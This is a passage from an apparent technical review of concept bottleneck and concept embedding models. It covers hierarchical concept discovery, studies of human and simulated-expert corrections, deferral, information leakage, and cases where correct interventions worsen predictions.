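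Participants judged the discovered name to be related to its parent concept in 67.9% of their answers, compared with 4.0% for random words. They judged the image to match the name in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The 67.9% combines 60.6% who answered "yes" and 7.3% who answered "they are the same". A name that means the same as its parent isn't a finer concept, so the figure for sub-concepts is closer to 61%.

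The comparison images also made the test very easy to pass. A random ImageNet image almost never shows a ship. If the parent is "vehicle", a random image of a vehicle would have been a better comparison, because it would test whether the label picks out ships in particular or vehicles in general.

The 54.8% is the more important result for corrections. In 38.7% of cases, participants said that the image did not show the named sub-concept, although the training label marked it as present. Some of these disagreements may come from the naming step, which has to describe each group of images with a single common word. CLIP might have picked the wrong word for what the images in a group share, or the group itself may be a mixture. Either way, people who go by the displayed names would often contradict the labels that the model learned from.

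The study also did not measure how many images Concept Splitting failed to label. Participants saw images labelled "ships", but nobody checked how many images of ships lacked that label.

Hill and colleagues leave open whether people would find finer corrections worth making. A longer list of concepts gives people more ways to correct a prediction, but also more to read. The researchers suggest another user study to measure the mental effort involved.

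### How much the vectors lose

The discovered labels can be wrong because the CEM's vectors don't separate the sub-concepts cleanly, or because the autoencoder fails to find a separation that is there. To tell these causes apart, the group repeated the MNIST-ADD experiment with artificial one-hot vectors, in which exactly one number is not zero. For the parent "the first digit is greater than three", they represented a 4 as $(1, 0, 0)$, a 5 as $(0, 1, 0)$ and a 6 as $(0, 0, 1)$.

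Concept Splitting recovered the digits almost perfectly. The HiCEM trained on the resulting labels predicted the digits with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.93 for one trained on labels from a real CEM. Both models use the same images, so the difference must come from errors in the discovered labels rather than from the digits being too hard to recognise.

These errors had surprisingly little effect on this task. With perfect vectors, class accuracy rose from 92% to 93%, and corrections became only slightly more effective.

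The experiment is too narrow to support the group's inference that Concept Splitting would work on any vectors that encode sub-concepts. One-hot vectors give each digit its own direction, which is the arrangement a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. Other vectors could encode the same information in a form that is much harder for a sparse autoencoder to separate.

### A third level

A HiCEM can place "apple" under "fruit", but it cannot then place "red apple" under "apple". In March 2026, Hill and colleagues extended the discovery method and the model to deeper hierarchies.

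Multi-Level Concept Splitting uses an autoencoder with two levels of features. The upper level has 4,096 features, and each of them has its own dictionary of 512 finer ones. For a concept's vector $e$, the autoencoder keeps a set $A$ of the 32 strongest upper features. For each upper feature $\ell$ in that set, a separate encoder then looks at $e$ again and keeps a set $A_\ell$ of the 16 strongest finer features. The decoder adds up all the active directions:

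$$\hat{e} = \sum_{\ell \in A} \Big( z_\ell\, d_\ell + \sum_{j \in A_\ell} z_{\ell j}\, d_{\ell j} \Big).$$

A lower-level feature can contribute only when the feature above it is on, so a photograph can't receive the label "red apple" without the label "apple". This prevents one form of feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces the general one above it. But it also passes errors down to the lower level. If the "apple" feature misses a fifth of the red apples, the label "red apple" must miss at least those.

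There are now over two million finer features. Up to 512 of them can be active at once, along with 32 upper ones, to rebuild a vector of 16 numbers, so the pressure towards meaningful features is even weaker than before. The experiments again relied on a concept bank and the 0.7 rule to pick out the useful features.

The new model, Deep-HiCEM, computes a parent's probability in the same way as a CEM, directly from its two preliminary vectors:

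$$\hat{p}_i = s\big([\tilde{c}_i^+, \tilde{c}_i^-]\big).$$

In a HiCEM, the parent's probability depends on the listed sub-concepts, so ruling out "onion" could lower the probability of "vegetables" even when a courgette was present. A Deep-HiCEM avoids this because the probability of "vegetables" no longer depends on that of "onion". But the formula doesn't keep the two levels consistent, so the model could give "carrot" a probability of 0.9 and "vegetables" only 0.2. If a person then confirms the carrot, the model can mark the parent as present too.

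Each sub-concept also has its own "present" and "absent" vectors, which the model mixes by the sub-concept's probability. To build the parent's "present" vector, the model joins its $n$ positive sub-concepts' mixtures end to end, and a learned layer called the embedding compressor reduces them to the usual length:

$$\hat{c}_i^+ = W\,[\hat{c}_{i1}, \dots, \hat{c}_{in}] + b.$$

For five vegetables, each with a vector of 16 numbers, the layer turns 80 numbers into 16. If a sub-concept has finer concepts below it, the model first builds the sub-concept's vectors from theirs in the same way.

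This compressor replaces the HiCEM's weighted sum and changes what can happen to siblings. Take the photograph of onions and carrots again, with probabilities of 0.2 for onion and 0.7 for carrot. Let the "present" vectors be $(1, 0)$ for onion and $(0, 1)$ for carrot, and the "absent" vectors $(-0.2, 0)$ and $(0, -0.2)$. Suppose, for simplicity, that the compressor just adds the two mixtures. Before any correction, the parent's vector is

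$$(0.2 - 0.16,\ 0.7 - 0.06) = (0.04,\ 0.64).$$

If a person confirms the onion and the carrot keeps its probability, the vector becomes $(1, 0.64)$. Under the HiCEM's rule, it would become $(1, 0)$. The Deep-HiCEM paper says that confirming a sub-concept may also update its parent, but mentions no change to its siblings. The new architecture at least lets a person confirm both vegetables.

Absent sub-concepts also contribute to the sum. For a photograph of a courgette, a HiCEM's "present" vector can be almost zero because neither onion nor carrot is likely. For the same photograph, the example above gives a vector close to $(-0.2, -0.2)$, which a label predictor could learn to associate with a vegetable other than onion or carrot.

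### Red apples and the wrong potatoes

To test the third level, the group made PseudoKitchens-2, with five varieties of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. It has 12 recipes, and some allow only certain varieties. Apple crumble allows one variety of apple, for example, and chips allow three of the five varieties of potato.

Deep-HiCEM predicted the matched ingredients with an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 and the matched varieties, one level lower, with 0.79. As before, these averages leave out the unmatched concepts. Most of the varieties in the bank had a match in every run. The other datasets have no labels for a third level, so the group could evaluate only the sub-concepts there. The scores were close to a HiCEM's, with the largest drop on AwA2, from 0.88 to 0.85.

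Deep-HiCEM hardly changed class accuracy either. On PseudoKitchens-2 it scored 58%, against 57% for a HiCEM, 59% for a CEM and 63% for a network without concepts. On birds it scored 73%, one point below the HiCEM and six below the flat CEM with discovered concepts. Deep-HiCEM doesn't use the weighted sum and did no better on birds, so the sum is unlikely to be the only reason for the HiCEM's loss there. Deep-HiCEM still sends everything about the sub-concepts through the parents' embeddings.

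Many corrections to the discovered concepts improved accuracy, but others had no effect or reduced it, particularly on PseudoKitchens-2. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause, and call for further investigation. Corrections to the supplied concepts worked as well as they did in a HiCEM.

The recipes may also have limited how much correcting the varieties could help. Apple crumble is the only recipe with both apples and flour, and the salad is the only one with both apples and potatoes. Someone who knows all the ingredients can identify either dish without knowing the variety. Correcting a variety could then help mainly when the model has missed or misread another ingredient, while a badly learned label could cause errors on any photograph. A fairer test of the third level would include two recipes that differ only in the kind of apple.

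### A different method with a similar name

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) uses an existing hierarchy, such as WordNet, to break down CLIP's image vectors. Despite its name, the method is not a version of the HiCEM. It represents each class by the average vector of its images and each broader category by the average of its children, then subtracts each parent's vector from its child's. The difference between "polar bear" and "bear", for instance, corresponds roughly to thick white fur. To explain an image, the method searches for a path from the top of the hierarchy to a class, where the differences along the path add up to roughly the image's vector. It keeps several candidate paths at each level, so one early mistake needn't ruin the result. On three image collections, this identified the correct path more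 accurately than a search that ignored the hierarchy. It also classified images better than the other interpretable methods when there were few training images per class. The method depends on the quality of the hierarchy, and it describes each image by a single path, so it isn't designed to list both the onions and the carrots in one photograph. The paper doesn't test corrections.

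## Missing concepts and fallible experts (2026)

Most intervention curves assume that the person always answers correctly and that the concepts were well chosen. Both assumptions are hard to test on real photographs, because nobody knows exactly which properties determine the class or how many labels are wrong. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong values, but a real expert gets some answers right and others wrong.

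Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoided the problem by inventing a task. A program draws cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, in images 32 pixels wide. An expert can see a robot's body parts but can't easily tell its type, which depends on a score:

$$s = 6n + 8\,[\text{pointy feet}] - 3\,[\text{knees}] - 2\,[\text{elbows}] - 16.5.$$

Each bracket is 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is how many of five other features it has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The robot is a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2\,s)$, which is close to 0 or 1 for 92% of robots.

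The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training images show only six of these shapes, while the test images show all ten equally often, so 40% of the test robots have feet of a shape absent from training.

The team trained models on several sets of concepts. The "oracle" set has seven concepts from the rule, including "pointy feet" but not elbows. The "discovered" set resembles a list that annotators would make from what they see in the training images. It replaces "pointy feet" with the six familiar shapes, giving 12 concepts. A robot with unfamiliar feet has none of these six shapes, so you can't tell from its labels whether its feet are pointy. In three further sets, AI models chose the concepts, labelled them or did both.

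Corrections came from three sources: the true labels, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which looked at a larger version of the image. Each robot received corrections only if they had more than a 20% chance of changing the prediction. "All" in the table below therefore means every concept of those robots, which were roughly three in ten for the scalar model with the oracle set. The figures are percentages of correct classes, averaged over ten training runs:

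| Concepts and model | Source of corrections | None | At most 1 | At most 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, scalar | True labels | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| | Simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| | Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Oracle, CEM | True labels | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| | Simulated expert | 84.2 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| | Language model | 84.2 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
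| Discovered, scalar | True labels | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| | Simulated expert | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| | Language model | 77.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Discovered, CEM | True labels | 85.8 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| | Simulated expert | 85.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| | Language model | 85.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 84.8 |

A network without concepts reached 88%.

### Why more expert answers made things worse

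With the oracle set, one true correction raised the scalar model's accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%. There was little left to gain after that, because the set leaves out elbows. If all combinations of body parts are equally common, the best possible accuracy from its seven labels is about 93% under the scoring rule.

One answer from the simulated expert raised accuracy to 88.6%, but further answers lowered it to 86.0%. The concept set is the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the expert's mistakes.

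Most of the pattern is due to the knees. The scalar model detects them no better than chance, so an expert who is right 80% of the time is a clear improvement. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the label predictor ignore knees, correcting every concept gained only one or two points instead of about eight, so the model must already be right about most of the other concepts. Replacing those predictions with an expert's answers, which are wrong a fifth of the time, adds more errors than it removes. An expert who answers all seven questions gets them all right only 21% of the time ($0.8^7$).

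Making the model ignore knees also raised its accuracy before any correction. A developer who looked only at that accuracy would have approved a change that removed most of the benefit of corrections.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but only half the time on knees. Its corrections slightly lowered the scalar model's accuracy with the oracle set. Replacing only the language model's answers about knees with the expert's raised accuracy after one correction from 83.9% to 88.5%. The opposite swap lowered the expert's result from 88.6% to 84.0%. So a helper's average accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness, which depends on whether the helper is right about the concepts that the model gets wrong.

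The CEM started at almost the same accuracy as the scalar model but gained less from true labels, and the expert's answers left its accuracy about where it started. Replacing true labels with the expert's answers on every concept lowered the CEM's accuracy by 4.6 points and the scalar model's by 6.0. The earlier experiments showed the same trade-off, in which a CEM that responded weakly to wrong values also responded weakly to right ones.

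### Unfamiliar feet

The discovered set lacks a concept. Even with every concept in the set corrected, the scalar model stayed about two points below the network without concepts. It correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others. Under the scoring rule, 77% is about the highest accuracy possible from the remaining labels, so a better label predictor wouldn't help.

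A CEM can avoid this limit in principle, because its vectors come from the image. It started eight points ahead of the scalar model but never clearly outperformed the network without concepts.

To find out why, the team collected the vectors that four trained CEMs produced for the six foot concepts on robots with unfamiliar feet. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell pointy feet from flat ones using those vectors. When trained on some of these robots and tested on the rest, the probe was at least 99% accurate. When trained on familiar feet instead, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90%, depending on the CEM. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that the CEM's label predictor had not learned to use.

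The label predictor's scores show the same pattern. On familiar feet, switching from flat to pointy changed the score for "Glorp" by 8 to 13 points on average. On unfamiliar feet, the average change was 7.7 points in one CEM and 0.1 to 1.6 points in the other three. Before any correction, the CEM with the 7.7-point change correctly classified 83% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, and the others 71% to 74%.

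The team concludes that the CEM encodes the missing concept but makes little use of it. The claim that it encodes the concept may be too strong. The probe trains on only four unfamiliar shapes, two pointy and two flat, so it could learn to recognise each shape separately, and the vectors could pass this test without representing pointiness. In either case, a person can't help, because the truthful answer to all six questions about the feet is "absent".

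Missing concepts harmed the energy-based model in a different way. The model uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the class. Retraining it without the concept terms in its loss raised its accuracy before corrections by about eight points, so learning the incomplete list of concepts had evidently made the encoding worse for predicting the class.

### When "present" and "absent" are nearly the same vector

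ProbCBM, the probabilistic model from the tests on noisy images, replaces a corrected concept's vector with a learned constant for "present" or "absent". With the discovered set, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.3% after up to three true corrections and returned to 86.1% only when all the concepts were correct.

Skirzyński and colleagues trace this to ProbCBM training the two constants to match its concept detector. If the detector can't distinguish robots with knees from robots without them, nothing in training separates the constants, and they end up nearly identical. A correction then replaces the vector that came from the image with a constant that gives the label predictor almost no information.

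The effect is clearest in a second version of the task, where a robot's type depends only on its mouth, feet and knees, and 87.5% of robots are Glorps. ProbCBM's detector was at chance on two of these three concepts, and the model called every robot a Glorp. One true correction left its accuracy at 87.5%, and making all the corrections raised it only to 91.6%. The CEM's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.2% with one correction and 95.9% with all of them. The scalar model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 95.2% with one and 97.3% with all.

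Here RandInt works as intended, because it lets the class loss push the CEM's two vectors apart. The vectors can separate even if the image shows nothing about the knees, because their generators have separate constant terms. A CEM can therefore learn to use an answer about the knees that it couldn't have predicted from the image.

Corrections did much worse with the three automatic concept sets. On the set written by a language model, a scalar model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 55.4% when the simulated expert answered every question and to 41.1% when Gemini did. Even true labels lowered its accuracy. The CEM's accuracy stayed at about 85% whoever answered, partly because only about 5% of robots qualified for corrections.

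### Asking only when the expert is likely to know better

Since accuracy falls with the expert's answers, one possible remedy is to use them only where they are more reliable than the model's. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a scalar model to make this choice. For each concept, the model can answer "present", answer "absent" or defer to a person. It can also defer on the class.

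A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and each deferral costs an additional $\lambda$. The model should therefore defer when

$$P(\text{expert wrong}) + \lambda < P(\text{model wrong}).$$

For the knees, the model is wrong 50% of the time and the expert 20%, so deferring is better if $\lambda$ is below 0.3. If the model is wrong about antennae only 5% of the time, it should never defer to this expert on them. The probabilities depend on the image, so a model could defer on a dark photograph and make its own prediction on a clear one.

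Counting errors gives training no useful gradient, so the group uses a smoother loss. For each concept, and for the class, it is

$$-\log p(\text{truth}) - (1-\lambda)\,[\text{expert right}]\,\log p(\text{defer}) - \lambda\,[\text{expert wrong}] \sum_k \log p(k),$$

where $k$ runs over the ordinary answers. The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards deferring on examples that the expert got right, and the third moves probability back to the ordinary answers where the expert was wrong. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising this loss also minimises the expected cost, under conditions that include training the concept encoder and label predictor separately and sharing no parameters between concepts.

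The method requires a record of the expert's answers on training examples. The group simulated most of these answers. On artificial data, their experts were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time, and on CUB they drew concept answers at random according to how uncertain the original annotators had been. With an infallible expert and $\lambda$ below 0.05, the model deferred every class decision on the artificial data to the expert, so accuracy was perfect. Overall, the group concludes that the models predict well but require more work from people.

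They also report that deferring helps considerably when concepts are missing. A birdwatcher who has no way to tell the model that a bird is large can still label it a raven if the model defers on the species. But the person then has to know the species, and concepts were meant to remove that requirement. The loss also treats errors on all concepts alike, so the model might defer to the person on a concept that is irrelevant to the class.

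Skirzyński and colleagues measured the work saved in a second task, checking whether handwritten Sudoku boards are valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. A model had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided. It could defer other boards, and a person then verified individual concepts, always correctly. The work saved is the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts the person verifies.

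On clearly legible boards, the scalar model saved 79.8% of the work without help, 81.9% with up to three concepts verified per deferred board, and only 74.5% with no limit on verification. The CEM saved 72.5%, 80.5% and 86.1%, with a standard error of nearly ten points on each figure. Even with all 27 concepts correct, the scalar model remained too uncertain to decide 42% of its deferred boards, compared with 12% for the CEM. The scalar model gave boards that broke just two rules an 89% chance of being valid. So correcting a concept can fail to help if the label predictor hasn't learned how that concept affects the label.

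### What people did with the corrections

The experts in these tests were simulated. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 real people recruited online. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received no feedback. The model was a scalar concept bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

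The researchers assigned people to four levels of help, although they had to adjust the later assignments in the sparrow study because so many people failed attention checks. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Predicted class and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

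Every kind of help improved accuracy on emails. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models, and particularly the option to change concepts, can improve the joint accuracy of people and models. The table gives little support for the claim about changing concepts, because that option added at most one point over only seeing them. The best groups were also only three points above the model's own accuracy of 80%.

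One reason is that people left most of the model's mistakes alone. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts on sparrows and 22% on emails, and about a third of those who could change concepts never did. They also changed 5% of the right concepts on sparrows and 9% on emails. These last two rates are low, but they apply to more concepts, because most are right to begin with. On an email with one wrong concept and five right ones, people would make an average of 0.22 changes that agree with the labels and 0.45 that contradict them. On a sparrow with the same split, the averages would be 0.33 and 0.25.

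This may help explain why changing concepts was associated with more accurate answers only on sparrows. People were right on 88% of the sparrows when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The researchers attribute the difference to the email concepts being vaguer and the email task being more familiar. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails.

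The models also differed in how much they gained from true concept values. The sparrow model's accuracy on its test images rose from 81% to 100%, while the email model's stayed at about 93%. Even perfect corrections could therefore have fixed very few of the email model's errors overall.

People who changed at least one concept during the sparrow study reached 86%, significantly more than the 79% of those who saw only the predicted class. This was not significantly higher than the 82% of people who saw concepts but couldn't change them. Those who made changes chose to do so, and they may simply have been more careful. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, since selecting participants the same way made no such difference in the email task.

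When the sparrow model was wrong, people who could change its concepts were right 60% of the time. Judging by their overall accuracy, people without any help must have been right roughly 70% of the time on the same birds. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the model's mistakes may have misled people even though they could correct them.

Compared with having no help, changing concepts made people more confident about sparrows but not about emails. In both studies, people who changed concepts rated the model as less able to outperform a human novice than people who saw only its prediction did. The researchers didn't report how long people took, so it's unclear whether the small gains were worth the effort.

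Few other studies have let people correct concepts themselves. Bogani and colleagues single out one by Furby and colleagues (2025), in which interaction seemed to help people play Blackjack, particularly when the model was inaccurate. The study had 13 people in each group. A second part tested people with expertise in dermatology but had no unaided group for comparison. None of the studies that Bogani and colleagues describe in detail had people correct a CEM, so it is unknown how often people would notice its mistakes, or whether its smaller response to each answer would discourage them from giving more.

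## When a true correction worsens the prediction (2026)

Suppose a model predicts a number by adding a concept's score to a residual, which is a number it computes from the image that is not tied to any named concept. On one image the concept is present, but the model scores it 0. The model has learned to produce a residual of 1 on images like this, so it correctly predicts 1. A person then corrects the concept's score to 1. The residual stays at 1, so the prediction becomes 2, which is wrong.

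The person's correction was right, but the prediction got worse because the residual had been compensating for the concept's error and continued to do so after the error was fixed. Corrections had already increased prediction error in some tests on knee X-rays and skin photographs, where researchers suspected leakage. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to remove the extra information from the bottleneck or keep it and train the model to handle corrections.

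### Removing the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training imposes no real bottleneck because it requires each concept's representation to predict the concept but not to exclude other information. The representation could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

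Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a term that ties each concept's raw score $z_j$ to a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j} + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2,$$

where $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Without the last term, "black plumage" could score 2 on crows and 4 on ravens, and both scores would count as "present". The last term pulls both towards 3. The model also adds random noise to every score, which drowns out small differences. A correction sets the score to 3 or −3, so the label predictor receives a value close to those it saw in training.

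To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from training. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about each property the bottleneck removed, beyond what the true concept labels removed. Two of their five datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, contain artificial images in which the class is an object's shape. In this table, the first number in each pair is the leakage and the second is the class accuracy before any correction, both in per cent:

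| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0 / 100 | 45.5 / 100 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Scalar | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| CEM | 43.2 / 100 | 15.8 / 100 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 1.1 / 90.7 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
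| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The CEM clearly leaked more than the network without concepts on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, but not on the other three datasets. It also kept details unrelated to the class. On MPI3D, its vectors removed 15.5% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, compared with 7.4% for the scalar model and none for the minimal one.

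The measure can miss leakage of the class itself, because a network can encode the object's shape directly without encoding the withheld wall and floor colours. With the weak penalty, the minimal model's leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but its accuracy was still 100%. The strong penalty reduced accuracy to 30%, so the weakly penalised scores must have contained much more information about the shape than the concepts did.

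Almudévar and colleagues say that the lower accuracy shouldn't count against their model, because it means the predictions depend less on information outside the listed concepts. That is reasonable for someone who wants the concepts to account for the whole prediction, but it is little help to a user who needs the right class from a model that is right a quarter of the time.

In the correction tests, the error of ordinary scalar models sometimes rose after several concepts had been corrected. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty generally did best, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, all models responded to corrections about equally well. On the two artificial datasets, corrections had little effect because the concepts contain little information about the shape. The group discusses no corrections to CEMs.

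*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises $I(X; C)$, the total information that the concept representations carry about the image. This includes the information needed to predict the concepts, so the penalty competes with the concept loss. The minimal model's penalty applies only to the information that remains once the true label is known.

Their models output a mean and a spread for each concept score and draw the score at random from that distribution. One version of the penalty compares how probable a score is given its own image with how probable it is across other images. A large difference means the score contains a lot of information about the image.

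Galliamov and colleagues added the penalty to several designs, including IntCEM, the version of the CEM trained on sequences of corrections. IntCEM's accuracy on birds rose from 75.9% to 77.8% with one version of the penalty and to 77.3% with the other. Its leakage score, which measures how much each concept's representation reveals about other concepts, fell from 8.7 to about 6.1, still above the 3.8 to 4.7 of the scalar models without any penalty.

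With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the group corrected more concepts, whereas the accuracy of jointly trained scalar models dipped partway through. When the group replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random labels, the penalised scalar model's accuracy, averaged over the intervention curve, fell from 65.6% to 30.5%, and the ordinary model's fell from 54.4% to 32.1%. The penalised model's larger fall suggests that it relied more on its concepts.

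It is less clear that removing information caused these improvements. Galliamov and colleagues estimate that ordinary scalar models carried less information about the image than the penalised ones, and suggest that the ordinary models discard useful details along with the rest. Raising the strength of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 also changed accuracy on birds by less than one percentage point. The random noise that comes with the penalty may explain part of the gain, but the group's comparison of strengths doesn't include a model with the noise and a penalty of zero.

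### Keeping it and training for corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that removing all leakage makes these models impractical, because most concept sets are incomplete. Asking a language model to write the concept list doesn't solve this, since classifiers built on such lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He argues only that some leakage can be benign, and he defines benign leakage by two conditions.

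The definition divides each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. $R$ stands for all the residuals together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The residuals should also contain any information about the class that is in the image but not in the concept labels. For example, if the concepts don't include size, the residuals must keep whatever distinguishes the large raven from the smaller crow.

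The second condition, localisation, is

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. The part that a correction changes should tell us as much about the class, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true label does, given the other true labels. Suppose "large" is a concept and the residual holds a second copy of it. The part that the birdwatcher corrects then adds nothing new, and the condition fails.

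For sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training with $L_{\text{int}}$, the class loss after correcting every concept, which RandInt approximates. When the corrected bottleneck consists of the true concepts and the residuals, the lowest cross-entropy that any label predictor can reach is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the quantity that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach this minimum. It also assumes that a correction cleanly replaces the concept part, so it can't show that training will produce localisation. He relies instead on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than ones that store the same information twice.

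His main experiments use the version of CUB with 22 concepts. On this dataset, corrections didn't improve hybrid models with 500 free numbers, CEMs trained without RandInt or some jointly trained scalar models. After he added $L_{\text{int}}$, corrections improved all of them. The extra loss lengthened the CEM's training by about 10%. The CEM's results appear only as curves, so the size of its gain is hard to compare with the earlier tables.

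On the full set of 112 concepts, corrections improved CEMs without RandInt or $L_{\text{int}}$, but only slightly. A complete list of concepts therefore isn't enough to make a CEM respond well to corrections.

The hybrid model is the more surprising success, because correcting its concepts had little effect in earlier tests. With $L_{\text{int}}$, it classified 73.3% of the birds correctly before any correction, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained scalar model, and the two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model's label predictor gives to each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared 2.0 with the independent model.

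He takes this as evidence that the hybrid uses concepts much as a model without leakage does. It is good evidence that the concepts matter to the hybrid's predictions, but the comparison leaves out the many smaller weights. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 points must come from information that the concept labels lack, and 500 free numbers can supply a lot of that information even with modest weights.

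Another experiment started from an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga chose one unit for each concept and set it to the true label when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. The trained network responded to corrections, and the chosen units predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.81. This supports the hypothesis about simple solutions, since nothing directly rewarded the units for predicting concepts.

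He found similar results on four other tasks, including SUN, a collection with 717 classes and only about 20 images of each. On SUN, he had to switch off a random 75% of the residual units during training to keep the models from memorising images. The exception was AwA2 with only nine concepts, where jointly trained scalar models with $L_{\text{int}}$ started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts. These models have no separate residual, so each correction overwrote some of the information that had made them accurate.

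### A correction that scrambles the rest

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, asked whether sufficiency and localisation are enough to make corrections safe. Let $R_S$ be the model's expected loss on the class after someone has corrected the concepts in the set $S$, with the residual unchanged. The intervention harm is

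$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_\varnothing$ is the expected loss before any correction. A positive value means that the true answers made the predictions worse on average. The harm is "endpoint" harm if $S$ contains every concept and "partial" harm if it contains only some.

Their theorem shows that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The proof uses an example with one concept $C$ and one unlabelled factor $U$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is $Y = C + bU$, where $b$ is a number above 1. The model mispredicts the concept with a small probability $p$.

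The example depends on how the residual stores $U$. The residual is 1 if $U$ differs from the *predicted* concept and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor recovers $U$ from the residual and the concept's value, then computes $C + bU$.

If $b = 10$, an image with $C = 1$ and $U = 1$ has a true label of 11. Suppose the model mispredicts the concept as 0. Because $U$ differs from this prediction, the residual is 1. From the concept of 0 and the residual of 1, the label predictor correctly infers that $U = 1$ and outputs $0 + 10 = 10$, which is off by 1.

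A person now corrects the concept to 1. The residual still encodes "different", so the label predictor wrongly decodes $U$ as 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10.

Over all images, the expected squared error rises from $p$ to $b^2 p$, or from 0.01 to 1 when $p = 0.01$ and $b = 10$. The residual keeps about 92% of the information about $U$ once the true concept is known, so sufficiency nearly holds. Localisation holds because the concept's value adds a full bit of information about the label, as the true concept would, but this is misleading because the residual can't be interpreted without that value.

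The gap in sufficiency shrinks only as $p$ does, so for the harm to be "as large as you like" while the gap shrinks, $b$ must grow, and the scale of the label grows with it. If we count wrong answers instead of squaring errors, this example shows no harm, because the model is wrong on the same images before and after the correction. The correction increases the error on those images from 1 to 10.

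The theorem also doesn't rule out using $L_{\text{int}}$ to fix this example. There is only one concept, so correcting it corrects them all, and the loss would be 1. Training could reduce it to 0 by storing $U$ in the residual. With several concepts, though, a person may stop before correcting all of them.

### Harm on the way to a good result

Suppose a model's answer is the first concept minus the second. In one image both concepts are present, so the right answer is 0. A shadow hides both, so the model scores each 0 and still answers 0. If a person corrects only the first concept, the answer becomes 1, which is worse than making no correction. Correcting the second concept as well returns the answer to 0.

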